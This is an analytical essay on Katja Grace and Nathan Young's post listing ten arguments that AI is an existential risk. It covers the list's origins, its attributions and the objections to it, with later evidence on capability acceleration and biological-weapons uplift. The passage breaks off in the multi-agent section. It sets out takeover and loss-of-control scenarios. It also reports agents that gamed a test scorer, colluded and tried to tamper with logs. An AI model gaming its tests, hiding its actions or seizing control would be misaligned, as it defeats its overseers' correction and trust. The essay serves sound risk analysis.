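# Katja Grace and Nathan Young's "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk"

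## What is the post, and how does it separate the arguments?

Katja Grace and Nathan Young published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on 13 August 2024 on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The post lists ten short arguments that AI poses an existential risk, with objections to each. They use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a drastic, lasting loss of human influence over the future.

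Grace led the 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI Impacts' large survey of AI researchers. Young, whose main interest is forecasting, wrote as a guest. Their post is a snapshot of AI Impacts' wiki page *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which lists Josh Hart as a third author. Grace and Young also posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk, and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

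The ten arguments, in the post's order:

1. **Competent non-aligned agents:** people will build capable AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.
2. **Second species:** AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals.
3. **Loss of control via inferiority:** people will hand most decisions to AI systems, because the systems decide better.
4. **Loss of control via speed:** events will move too fast for people to steer them.
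5. **Human non-alignment:** AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic.
6. **Catastrophic tools:** AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies.
7. **Powerful black boxes:** developers do not understand how their AI systems work inside.
8. **Multi-agent dynamics:** AI will intensify forms of competition that can leave everyone worse off.
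9. **Large impacts:** AI will change a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks.
10. **Expert opinion:** the people best placed to judge often give the risk a probability well above zero.

Each entry follows roughly the same template. Most open with a picture and an analogy. For example, the entry on loss of control via inferiority uses the coronation of the child king Henry VI, whose advisers were far more competent than he was. Each argument is then laid out in two to four steps, followed by one to three "selected counterarguments", the names of people who have "favorably discussed" the argument, a link to a longer wiki page, and a poll. The entries on powerful black boxes and expert opinion, however, list no one who has favorably discussed them. Those on multi-agent dynamics and large impacts have two premises each and no conclusion, so the reader has to supply the step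 from "large risks" to the end of humanity.

### How the list took shape

Richard Ngo had earlier separated the case for AI risk into six arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), written after a conference where people's reasons for worrying were surprisingly varied. Ngo called two arguments distinct if a person can believe either without believing the other. Ngo admitted that the sorting was subjective and the overlap significant, and did not necessarily endorse any of the six.

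AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) explicitly takes its name from Ngo's post, which gives a weak and a strong version of the argument. In the weak version, AI will matter at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the strong version, AI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and so probably not the one in charge. AI Impacts treats the strong version as a separate argument, the second species argument, so one item on Ngo's list became two in "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk".

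In August 2022, AI Impacts published a bibliography, *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022). Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) followed at the end of that month. It was meant to try out arguments on readers before they went into wiki pages about the arguments for AI risk and the replies to them. The essay addresses a single case in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably take control of the future. Most of the essay lists gaps in those steps, often with a sketch of what the world might look like if the gap is real. The three-step case reappears as the first entry in the 2024 post, and it is the only one of the ten with a premise about the goals of AI systems.

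By 18 June 2024 the wiki had a draft of the list, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, with eleven arguments and a note that it left out evidence from opinion. Eight of the eleven reached the August post more or less intact, some under new names ("normal people's utopias are catastrophic to one another" became human non-alignment). The other three were:

- the "vulnerable world" argument, that some technology may let small groups destroy on a huge scale without giving anyone else a defence;
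- the lone-actor argument, that destructive projects have so far needed many willing helpers and AI will do the helpers' work;
- the argument that powerful technologies make catastrophic accidents more likely.

All three moved under a new heading. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* treats them as versions of one argument, alongside a fourth about the faster discovery of dangerous technologies. That left nine arguments, and expert opinion, which is now included, brought the total to ten.

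By Ngo's test, the merger is odd. Someone can fear accidents without thinking that anybody wants to destroy humanity, while the vulnerable-world argument depends on some people wanting to, or being willing to risk it for another aim. The post also separates several arguments that AI Impacts had recently grouped together. AI Impacts' July 2024 wiki page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, sorts the arguments by scenario, and it lists the second species argument and both loss-of-control arguments as reasons to expect that "malign AI agents control the future". The page has four scenarios, plus some general evidence. Since the post could as easily have had four or eleven arguments, readers can infer little from the number ten about how strong the case is.

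### Why the ten do not add up

Grace and Young write in their first footnote that each argument is meant as a different line of reasoning, but that the arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some use different concepts to describe the same route to the same catastrophe, and readers may reasonably count two of them as one.

Shared evidence matters because of how evidence combines. The likelihood ratio of an argument is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a claim. Suppose someone starts out 10% confident that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then meets arguments with a likelihood ratio of 2:

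- After one such argument the odds are 2 to 9, or about 18%.
- After two independent ones the odds are 4 to 9, or about 31%.
- After two versions of the same reasoning the odds are still 2 to 9, or about 18%.

The final odds are the starting odds times the first argument's ratio, times the ratio the next argument has *for somebody who has already taken the first into account*. For a pure rewording, that second ratio is 1. For a partial overlap, it is between 1 and the ratio the argument would have on its own; at 1.5, the odds come to 3 to 9, or 25%. The error from misjudging overlap grows quickly with the length of the list. Ten independent arguments with a ratio of 2 would take our 10% sceptic past 99%, while ten rewordings of one such argument would leave them at 18%.

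Shared scenarios can cause a different error, which is counting the same risk twice. Two independent catastrophes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of at least one, but if two arguments describe the same catastrophe in different words, its chance is still 10%.

Ngo had already asked what to make of so many arguments for one conclusion. More arguments normally make a claim more likely, but weak arguments are easy to invent, and one strong argument outweighs many weak ones. Ngo took the proliferation as weak evidence against the arguments' quality, because it is fair to suspect motivated reasoning when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons. Ngo credits Beth Barnes with a good reply. A movement worried about nuclear weapons before they existed would have been right to worry, even if its members had different reasons. They could have feared that someone would use the weapons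 on purpose, that the weapons would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would run further than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics.

### Do the attributions hold?

The names under each argument lend it some authority, but Young is 80% confident that each person endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation. By that estimate, about four of the post's twenty attributions are wrong. The wording also differs between the post, where these people have "favorably discussed" an argument, and the wiki, where they "probably endorse" it.

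Young struggled to find proponents to quote for three of the arguments (multi-agent dynamics, large impacts and black boxes) and asked LessWrong readers for help in *Request for AI risk quotes*. The final post has no proponent for black boxes and one each for the other two, neither of whom fits the argument well.

The person named for multi-agent dynamics is the economist Robin Hanson. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* quotes a single sentence, on the "Malthusian implications for population and wages" of machine intelligence, from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which the wiki dates to 2001. Hanson models an economy in which machines become cheap enough to replace workers. Wages then fall with the price of computers, which halves every two years in the worked example, and machine intelligences multiply so fast that consumption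 per intelligence falls. Wages might even drop below what a human needs to live on. But Hanson adds in the next sentence that human incomes may rise rapidly if humans keep a constant share of the capital. The multi-agent argument requires competition that ends badly for all parties, whereas the owners of capital can do very well in this model. The paper does not discuss extinction or loss of control. The 15 August version of the wiki list has no name under multi-agent dynamics.

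The post lists Ngo under the large impacts argument. In the 2019 passage on the wiki, Ngo writes that AI will probably have a very large impact and that research into how to direct it could be very valuable. That is a reason to study AI, but the entry consists entirely of the step from large impacts to large risks, which Ngo does not take in the general statement of the argument. The strong version comes close, but AI Impacts files it elsewhere. The wiki's own five-step account also concludes only that AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence, which an optimist could accept.

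The strangest attribution is to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, under catastrophic tools. The "Bengio (2024)" passage comes from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Bengio chaired the report, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Chair's views. According to the passage, some experts worry about AI-assisted weapons, but there is "no strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk. Only its last sentence, that future large-scale threats are hard to rule out, gives the argument some support. The attribution is probably still right, because Bengio names catastrophic misuse among the greatest risks of advanced AI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. A line from that piece would have been a much better choice.

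The evidence in the Bengio passage is also dated. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), the successor to the 2024 report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back.

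The other two quotations under catastrophic tools do fit, since they match the argument's two premises about AI almost word for word. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc". Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016, feared that AI would speed up the development of enormously powerful technologies that could fall into the wrong hands.

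### Complaints about the list, and a verdict from elsewhere

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that a taxonomy is only valid if people can use it, and had expected different types of risk to have different remedies. The ten arguments often don't divide that way. The catastrophic tools argument covers both terrorists and accidents, but keeping a pathogen from terrorists is different work from making a laboratory safe. Meanwhile, better alignment (a closer match between an AI system's goals and human values) would reduce the risks described in several of the first four arguments. The same commenter found at least half of the arguments "extremely poorly defined". Grace and Young partly agree. They call a "line of reasoning" a vague construct, and one of their counterarguments to the large impacts argument is that its claim is too vague to check.

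Another blog reader found the list really useful but could not tell whether the arguments were meant to show that a catastrophe is possible or that it is likely. I think this is the most serious complaint for any reader who tries to vote.

In the June draft, the argument from agents concluded that there was "some chance" the future goes against human welfare. In the August post, it concludes that AIs *will* primarily control the future and gives no probability, while the expert opinion entry rests on medians of 0.4% to 5%. A reader can reject the claim that AIs will control the future and still think a 5% risk is far too high.

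On LessWrong, one reader called the counterarguments consistently bad and suspected that Grace and Young had not been talking to good critics. That is harsh on Grace, whose 2022 essay is full of objections, but some of the post's twenty counterarguments are thin. One of the two against loss of control via speed says only that it is not clear AI will produce very rapid changes, which denies a premise without giving a reason. The July wiki page has better, general counterarguments that are not in the post: human extinction is a rare event and should start from a low probability, nobody has tested this style of reasoning empirically, and concrete scenarios that look both plausible and realistic are scarce.

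Another LessWrong reader was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained that worry very well. People in the discussion that followed brought up super-persuasion (AI systems so persuasive that they could take over institutions), self-improvement, and instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals all give an agent reason to seek power. AI Impacts had already thought of these, but the summaries in the post are too short to include them. The June draft has a premise about AI systems manipulating situations to make decisions nobody had given them to make, which was gone by August. The July page lists self-improvement as a reason to think the risk, if there is one, is larger. Instrumental convergence is part of Grace's 2022 case.

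The post also has no overall verdict, but the July page does. There, AI Impacts writes that the balance of evidence appears to suggest a "substantial existential risk", though none of the arguments it knows of appears conclusive. In a note on the status of some arguments, it describes the second species argument and the argument from AI's superior competence as suggestive but, as stated, apparently not valid. It thinks the likelihood of malign agents taking over depends strongly on how likely one already thought it was that any arbitrary risk would destroy the world.

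Grace and Young send readers to the wiki for an up-to-date version of the list. Young made the last edit to that version on 15 August 2024, two days after the post. The wiki's pages on catastrophic tools and multi-agent dynamics date from 9 August, the page on large impacts from 13 August, and the page with the verdict from 15 July. The verdict page still has a notice that it "may currently be incoherent or inaccurate".

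## How could humans lose control to AI systems?

In the first four arguments on the list, humans lose control of the future. This happens because of AI systems' goals in the agents argument and because of their abilities in the second species argument. In the third argument, people hand over their decisions to AI systems, and in the fourth, they run out of time to make them.

### Competent non-aligned agents

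Grace and Young summarize an argument that people will build agents (AI systems that autonomously pursue goals) but won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. According to this argument, the agents will be competent enough to gain power, so they will control the future and direct it against human interests.

The longer wiki version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, opens with two assumptions that are not in the summary. The first is that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI, meaning systems at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and much better at some. The second is that nobody will make any special effort to reduce the risk. AI Impacts assumes this because the argument is meant to help people decide whether to make that effort, and does not claim that inaction is likely.

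The second assumption in the summary, "Humans won't figure out how," is a flat prediction that alignment work will fail, so anyone who expects that work to succeed has to reject the summary. They can still accept the wiki version, and even cite it as a reason to fund alignment work.

Step I of the wiki version is that at least some superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning they will systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. This is a weak requirement, which humans meet despite their inconsistent preferences. AI Impacts expects such systems partly because they will be economically valuable, and partly because machine learning may produce them even when nobody intends it. It also cites "coherence arguments", which may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will become more goal-directed over time.

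Step II is that the outcomes these systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts gives three reasons:

- Acceptable goals are hard to find. Nobody has a description of what any human wants, and goals that differ from human ones can quickly come into conflict with them because of instrumental convergence.
- Goals that are useful and terrible are easy to find. A system whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue might serve the company well for a while, and then gather resources and power with no regard for anything except laws that are still too expensive to break.
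- Developers don't know how to give a system any particular goal. Machine learning will generally produce systems whose goals differ from the ones their developers trained them towards.

Solving all three problems would still leave AI systems with different makers and goals, and the safer ones might well be more expensive or less popular. A reader of the AI Impacts blog thought the agents argument would convince more people with a better explanation of this social dilemma.

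Step III is that the systems achieve their goals. In the fast version, a system destroys humanity because humans oppose its goals. It does so with technologies or strategies that it is intelligent enough to devise, perhaps after rapidly improving itself. In the slow version, AI systems gradually gain power and resources because their intelligence makes both easier to get.

Step I doesn't quite support step III, because it is about "at least some" systems, whereas step III assumes that *most* superhuman systems have bad goals. On the fast route, one bad system may be enough for humans to lose control, but on the slow route, a few bad systems among many good ones might not be. AI Impacts more or less concedes this in its first objection, that the question is quantitative. The answer depends on how many systems have bad goals, how far those goals differ from ours, how much smarter the systems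 are, and how easily they can cause destruction.

The page is also inconsistent about how likely the conclusion is. An extinction-level bad future is "likely" by default in the heading, but in the text underneath, each step has only "substantial probability" and the conclusion a "non-negligible" one. If each of the three steps is 50% likely given the steps before it, the conclusion is 12.5% likely. The steps would need to average about 80% for the conclusion to be more likely than not.

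#### Objections to the three steps

The objection to step I is that useful goal-directedness may not be the dangerous kind. AI Impacts uses the example of horses, which have goals of a sort but don't pursue them zealously, and are plausibly worth much more to their owners than zealous horses would be. Zealous AI may therefore be easy to avoid, or even hard to build. Some agents in 2026 were zealous enough to be worrying. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes OpenAI agents that found a universal cheat for a test within four hours, then worked together for days on tricking the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A test score is far from an extinction-level goal, but these agents pursued it much more zealously than horses pursue their goals.

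AI Impacts counters step II by pointing out that humans already differ in their values without catastrophe. An AI system trained to match one person's values might fall well within the range of human variation even if the match is imperfect, but nobody knows how much divergence would be fatal.

A commenter on Grace and Young's LessWrong post thought that step had become much weaker since language models arrived. Today's models learn about the world from human writing and then work as assistants, so they already have a sophisticated understanding of human motivations. The usual reply is that a system can understand someone's values without sharing them, as a con artist does. The objection does weaken the first of AI Impacts' three reasons, since a model that can predict what people would approve of is something like a description of their goals. But it doesn't weaken the third, that training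 may instil goals other than the intended ones. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs are hard to explain as a simple failure to understand what their developers wanted.

There are three objections to step III. The first is that AI systems will compete with humans who have AI help of their own, so they should not be compared with unaided humans. That help is useful only if the humans' AI systems are trustworthy, which is the issue in step II. The second is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, and a superhuman designer of forks could not make forks twice as good. It is unclear how much room there is in persuasion, war or business strategy. The third is that power also comes from money, allies, legal standing and physical control, most of which humans have now. AI Impacts writes that it does not know why an advantage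 in intelligence should eventually outweigh all the others.

#### Why aren't corporations an existential risk?

Grace and Young also list the objection that the agents argument seems to apply to corporations, which pursue goals that are not quite human and can do far more than any one person. The argument's proponents therefore need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

One LessWrong commenter replied that no explanation is necessary, because some corporations obviously could be an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. When asked for a probability, the commenter declined to give one but listed corporate harms: Exxon suppressed its own research on climate change, several companies ignored signs that leaded petrol was dangerous, and a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed 3,787 people. These harms were terrible, but none came close to ending humanity, and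 the commenter admitted to not knowing the exact mechanism by which a corporation would do so.

Another reader then asked what keeps corporations in check, and whether the same things wouldn't also work on AI. The commenter answered that monitoring, incentives and penalties do, but that these already work badly on companies that can afford to get round them. For example, governments struggle to tax multinationals because the companies have so much money at stake that they hire teams of accountants and donate to politicians. An organisation with artificial general intelligence could put vastly more thought into finding loopholes.

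That is a decent answer, but it makes the agents argument depend on how much better AI systems will be at strategy than humans. If corporations are safe because they are only slightly better at strategy than the governments that police them, the argument works only if AI systems are much better, and AI Impacts does not claim to know that they will be.

#### Is the danger distant?

The fullest reply to the list is a LessWrong post, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, by an AI researcher and self-described "mild-AI-worrier". The author completely agrees with the agents argument in principle and calls it the core argument for existential risk from AI. But the author thinks current systems are "nowhere near" capable enough to control the future, so work on capabilities and safety should both continue. The author also argues that AI systems only need to be as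 aligned as they are powerful, so a chatbot that can't take actions is no existential risk, however misaligned it is.

A commenter asked whether "the foreseeable future" meant 3 years or 1,000. The commenter also asked why the author expected current methods to last, when the field had changed considerably in the previous six years and beyond recognition in the previous twenty.

The timing claim is less plausible now than when it was made. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (the confidence interval is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research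 work probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, whom the post names as a proponent of the agents argument, works at METR but had no part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The acceleration may not compound. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady at the new rate. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks much the same, so it could be the same one-off gain arriving later. Even then, progress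 would continue at the faster rate, which should not reassure anyone counting on dangerous AI being far off. By the reply's own standard, alignment now has to improve faster too.

### The second species argument

One argument in "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk" is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, that a "species" with abilities superior to ours would dominate us in the same way, and that AI will essentially be such a species. This argument has no premise about AI's goals.

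AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* explains dominance more clearly. When humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, humans usually get their way. The page also quotes a 2015 talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks why chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch. He answers that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

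One objection is that human dominance may come from culture rather than from individual brains. A lone human is little threat to a bear, but humans can store what they learn in language, tools and institutions, and pass it on. The post's summary partly accounts for this objection, because its first premise covers "cognitive and coordination abilities", while the wiki's version covers only cognitive ones. Even if the objection is right, culture may not give humans much of an advantage over AI systems, because these systems are trained on an enormous amount of recorded human culture, and copies of a model can share information far more easily than people can.

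The next objection is that intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among animals. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. A proponent can reply that the argument only requires intelligence to bring dominance above some threshold, which humans have crossed and elephants haven't. But humans are then the only example, and AI systems differ from humans in many more ways than humans differ from chimpanzees. AI Impacts adds that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, since calculators are better than every human at arithmetic without dominating anyone.

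The third objection is that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. This has some weight against fears of extinction. But Grace and Young's definition of existential risk includes a lasting loss of human influence, and colonised peoples did lose control of their affairs, often for generations. They regained it from other humans, whose abilities were no greater than theirs, so their example doesn't assure us that humanity could regain control from a superior species.

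*Ten counter-arguments* objects that the argument is missing a premise. Natural selection gave humans incentives to survive, reproduce and take over, but the AI systems we create need not have them. The author calls the argument "very vibe-based", though perhaps useful for people who can't imagine how AI could be dangerous at all.

Supporters of the second species argument seem to recognize that it is incomplete. Richard Ngo writes on the wiki that humanity might become the second most powerful species if AI systems don't want to obey us, a condition that the four-step summary omits. Joe Carlsmith, another named proponent, calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump. With Ngo's condition restored, the argument depends mostly on step II of the agents argument.

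### Loss of control via inferiority

In this argument, AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to them. Humans then lose control of the future, and a future outside human control will probably be bad for humans. The post's definition of existential risk already includes a drastic and lasting loss of control, so the argument doesn't need its last step.

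The comparison with the child king Henry VI shows the gap between official power and real power. A child monarch can sign or refuse to sign, but can't tell whether the advisers' plans serve the crown or the advisers. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes a similar comparison from Cotra, in which an eight-year-old with no trusted adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose someone to run it from many adult applicants. Interviews, work trials and references won't help much, because a candidate who only seems loyal will do as well as one who is.

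Grace and Young's first objection is that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and it has not disempowered them. A navigation app, for example, makes hundreds of small decisions to reach a destination the driver chose. But this software does narrow tasks, and its owners can usually see whether it succeeded. Managing a company or an army involves deciding what is worth doing, and the results can take years to judge. Cotra describes a future where humans do little more than rubber-stamp decisions that nobody understands.

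The second objection is that companies are more competent than individuals, but don't overpower them. People keep track of which companies are trustworthy and make them compete for customers, and could do the same with AI systems. Cotra's example of the eight-year-old directly challenges this, because the child has plenty of competing candidates and still can't tell them apart. Customers of ordinary companies get help from reviewers, courts and regulators, who all have human-level judgment. Whether AI systems could fill those roles for humans depends on whether people can trust them.

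*Ten counter-arguments* calls this the second species argument with "a different coat of paint". It also argues that humans have no control to lose, since humanity is a mess of conflicting incentives that nobody really steers. It adds that well-designed AI systems might even let people steer the future a bit better.

A commenter started from that mess and drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose a company's board insists that its chief executive use an AI adviser. The chief executive overrules the adviser and turns out to be wrong, so shareholders, who care about results rather than pride, trust the adviser a little more. If this keeps happening across competing companies, decisions pass to AI systems because companies that hold back fall behind. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It can happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone, so the inferiority argument doesn't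 just restate the second species argument. But the version with scheming advisers, like Henry VI's, is largely the same as the agents argument.

The first premise is not yet fully met. In November 2026 METR updated its measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If people notice this difference, it should slow the handover of the most important decisions to AI.

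### Loss of control via speed

Tetris gets faster until the player can no longer make good moves. In the same way, Grace and Young suggest, AI may speed up events until humans have no meaningful say in them, because people need time to make choices that are better than random. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to a car's stopping distance: perfect brakes are no use to a driver who has no time to react. The page lists four things that might speed up:

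1. AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace.
2. Developers may produce new AI systems much faster than earlier technologies of similar importance.
3. AI may produce other new technologies, such as weapons, much faster.
4. Society may change much faster as a result of new technology.

AI Impacts treats the first as a form of the inferiority argument. The second matches the worry, in the passage it quotes from Carlsmith, that people may have too little time to act between the first serious warning signs and highly capable AI. The four need not occur together. For example, new models could arrive every month in a society that takes years to adopt them, and *Ten counter-arguments* points to the many barriers to mass adoption.

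The main objection is that AI will also speed up human responses, by helping people detect problems, compare options and draft rules. But it may speed up those responses much more or much less than the events people are responding to. Software can scan for a new weakness in minutes, while a legislature still needs time to hear from the people it represents. If people can keep up only by letting AI systems respond on their own, the inferiority argument applies again.

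AI Impacts questions whether deliberate steering has ever had much to do with civilisation's survival. If it hasn't, losing it may matter less than the argument supposes. AI Impacts also notes that the same reasoning would support worrying about a wide range of technologies, many of which turned out fine. *Ten counter-arguments* accepts that a misaligned superintelligence arriving very suddenly would probably end humanity, but sees real danger only at that extreme. It considers a takeover within minutes of deployment extraordinarily unlikely, and argues that a few months could be enough time for decisions if people speed them up.

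*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) provides new evidence for the second version. It looks at how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after the initial stage of training. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage for two years, so the jump may reflect two years of ordinary human research taking effect at once. If so, the jump would be a poor guide to the future pace of progress, though developers and governments still had to cope with it when it came.

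Developers also have some choice over the pace. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the data to help developers agree on shared safety standards. Under the proposal, each company would commit to stop at common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay under a limit on loss alone while its models became much more capable.

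## What are the other six arguments?

None of the other six arguments requires an AI system that seeks power. The arguments from human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and multi-agent dynamics are mainly about what people will do with AI. The black-box argument is about how little developers understand the systems they build. The arguments from large impacts and expert opinion don't describe a catastrophe.

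### Human non-alignment

A utilitarian, a deep ecologist (someone who values nature for its own sake) and a Christian might support the same policies today. AI Impacts imagines giving each of them unlimited power. The utilitarian might replace the world with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, the ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each might see the other two futures as a terrible loss.

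The general argument is that people who broadly agree now may, if given much more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic. AI may give some people or groups that power, so most other people may find the result catastrophic.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes two explanations of why moral agreement would break down. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks moral systems agree because people fitted them to the same familiar cases. Nearly all of them condemn stealing from the poor, but they give wildly different answers about situations far from everyday life. Joe Carlsmith adds the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who only want to prevent suffering. They think alike and read the same blogs, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative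 utilitarians want an empty one.

Grace's explanation is competition for resources. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, each has a reason to take the other's supply.

One objection is that human values may turn out to be similar after enough reflection. Carlsmith's utilitarians count against this, because both groups have reflected on their values far more than most people, yet still disagree. A stronger objection is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it isn't specific to AI. AI Impacts concedes that this "isn't a problem of AI", but replies that AI may make people face it much sooner, before they have the tools to deal with it. That is a fair reply if, without AI, people would use the extra time to work out how to share power.

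Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether moderate people could restrain the rest. One pointed out that many people don't want their preferred policy everywhere and could be satisfied with a small region of the universe. Perhaps these people would band together against anyone who tried to seize all of it. One reply was that the side that wants to win always beats the side that wants to be left alone. Someone objected that no single nation has conquered all its possible rivals since the nuclear age began.

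Nuclear rivals who could destroy each other have shown restraint for decades, partly because each could still retaliate after an attack. But if one group got far enough ahead in AI to disarm the others, the others' willingness to share wouldn't protect them.

*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* accepts every step of this argument. Its author thinks the world would probably be worse off if only one country had nuclear weapons, and favours open-source AI for a similar reason, at least at 2024 levels of capability. But the next argument is that spreading powerful AI widely is dangerous.

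### Catastrophic tools

One argument's premises are that some non-AI technologies would endanger humanity if people developed them, that AI will speed up their development, and that AI will give more people access to them. AI Impacts suggests that a surge of intelligent effort might uncover several world-ending technologies in quick succession. Its example is Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission.

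AI Impacts gives four versions of this argument: faster discovery, small groups with great destructive power, unpopular projects that need few people, and accidents. Faster discovery would expose humanity to dangers such as engineered plagues sooner. The third version is that genocide is harder to carry out because few people will work on it and many will try to stop it, but it would become easier if AI did the work.

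The usual reply is that AI will also speed up defences. AI Impacts makes this reply to the version about faster discovery, since AI that does general intellectual work should also help people prevent disasters. The reply is weaker against the other versions. Even if AI designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to manufacture it and distribute it to billions of people, while an attacker may need only one successful release. Defenders have also never had much trouble finding willing helpers, so replacing helpers with AI benefits attackers more.

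Grace and Young offer two more objections. People may develop a catastrophic technology but never use it, and technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

#### What has changed since 2024?

The evidence that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge is much stronger than it was when the post came out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. Specialised biological tools are also easy to get. Of the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

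There is also some evidence for faster development. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used an AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria rather than humans.

The evidence about doing laboratory work is less alarming than the evidence about knowing how to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the other half could use only the internet.

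Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further in most of the individual steps, though. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

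The gap was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible if the main obstacle for novices is practical skill. But the laboratory trial is not strong evidence about the models of late 2026, because it used models from the summer of 2025 and so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

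Official warnings have become more serious too. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. He said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. In September, Anthropic described five cases of people using its Claude models for biological work that could have weapons applications, but it did not claim that they intended harm.

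This evidence makes the premise about access more plausible than it was in 2024, but it doesn't establish a risk of extinction. A weapon that killed a million people would be a historic catastrophe, but more than 99.9% of humanity would survive. The argument requires a technology that could kill nearly everyone or permanently wreck civilisation, and none of these studies tested for that.

### Multi-agent dynamics

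Grace and Young argue that competition can trap people in outcomes none of them would choose, and that AI will make the relevant competitions more intense. Rabbits in Australia, for example, multiplied until the government introduced a disease to control them, but rabbits that bred less would only have left fewer descendants.

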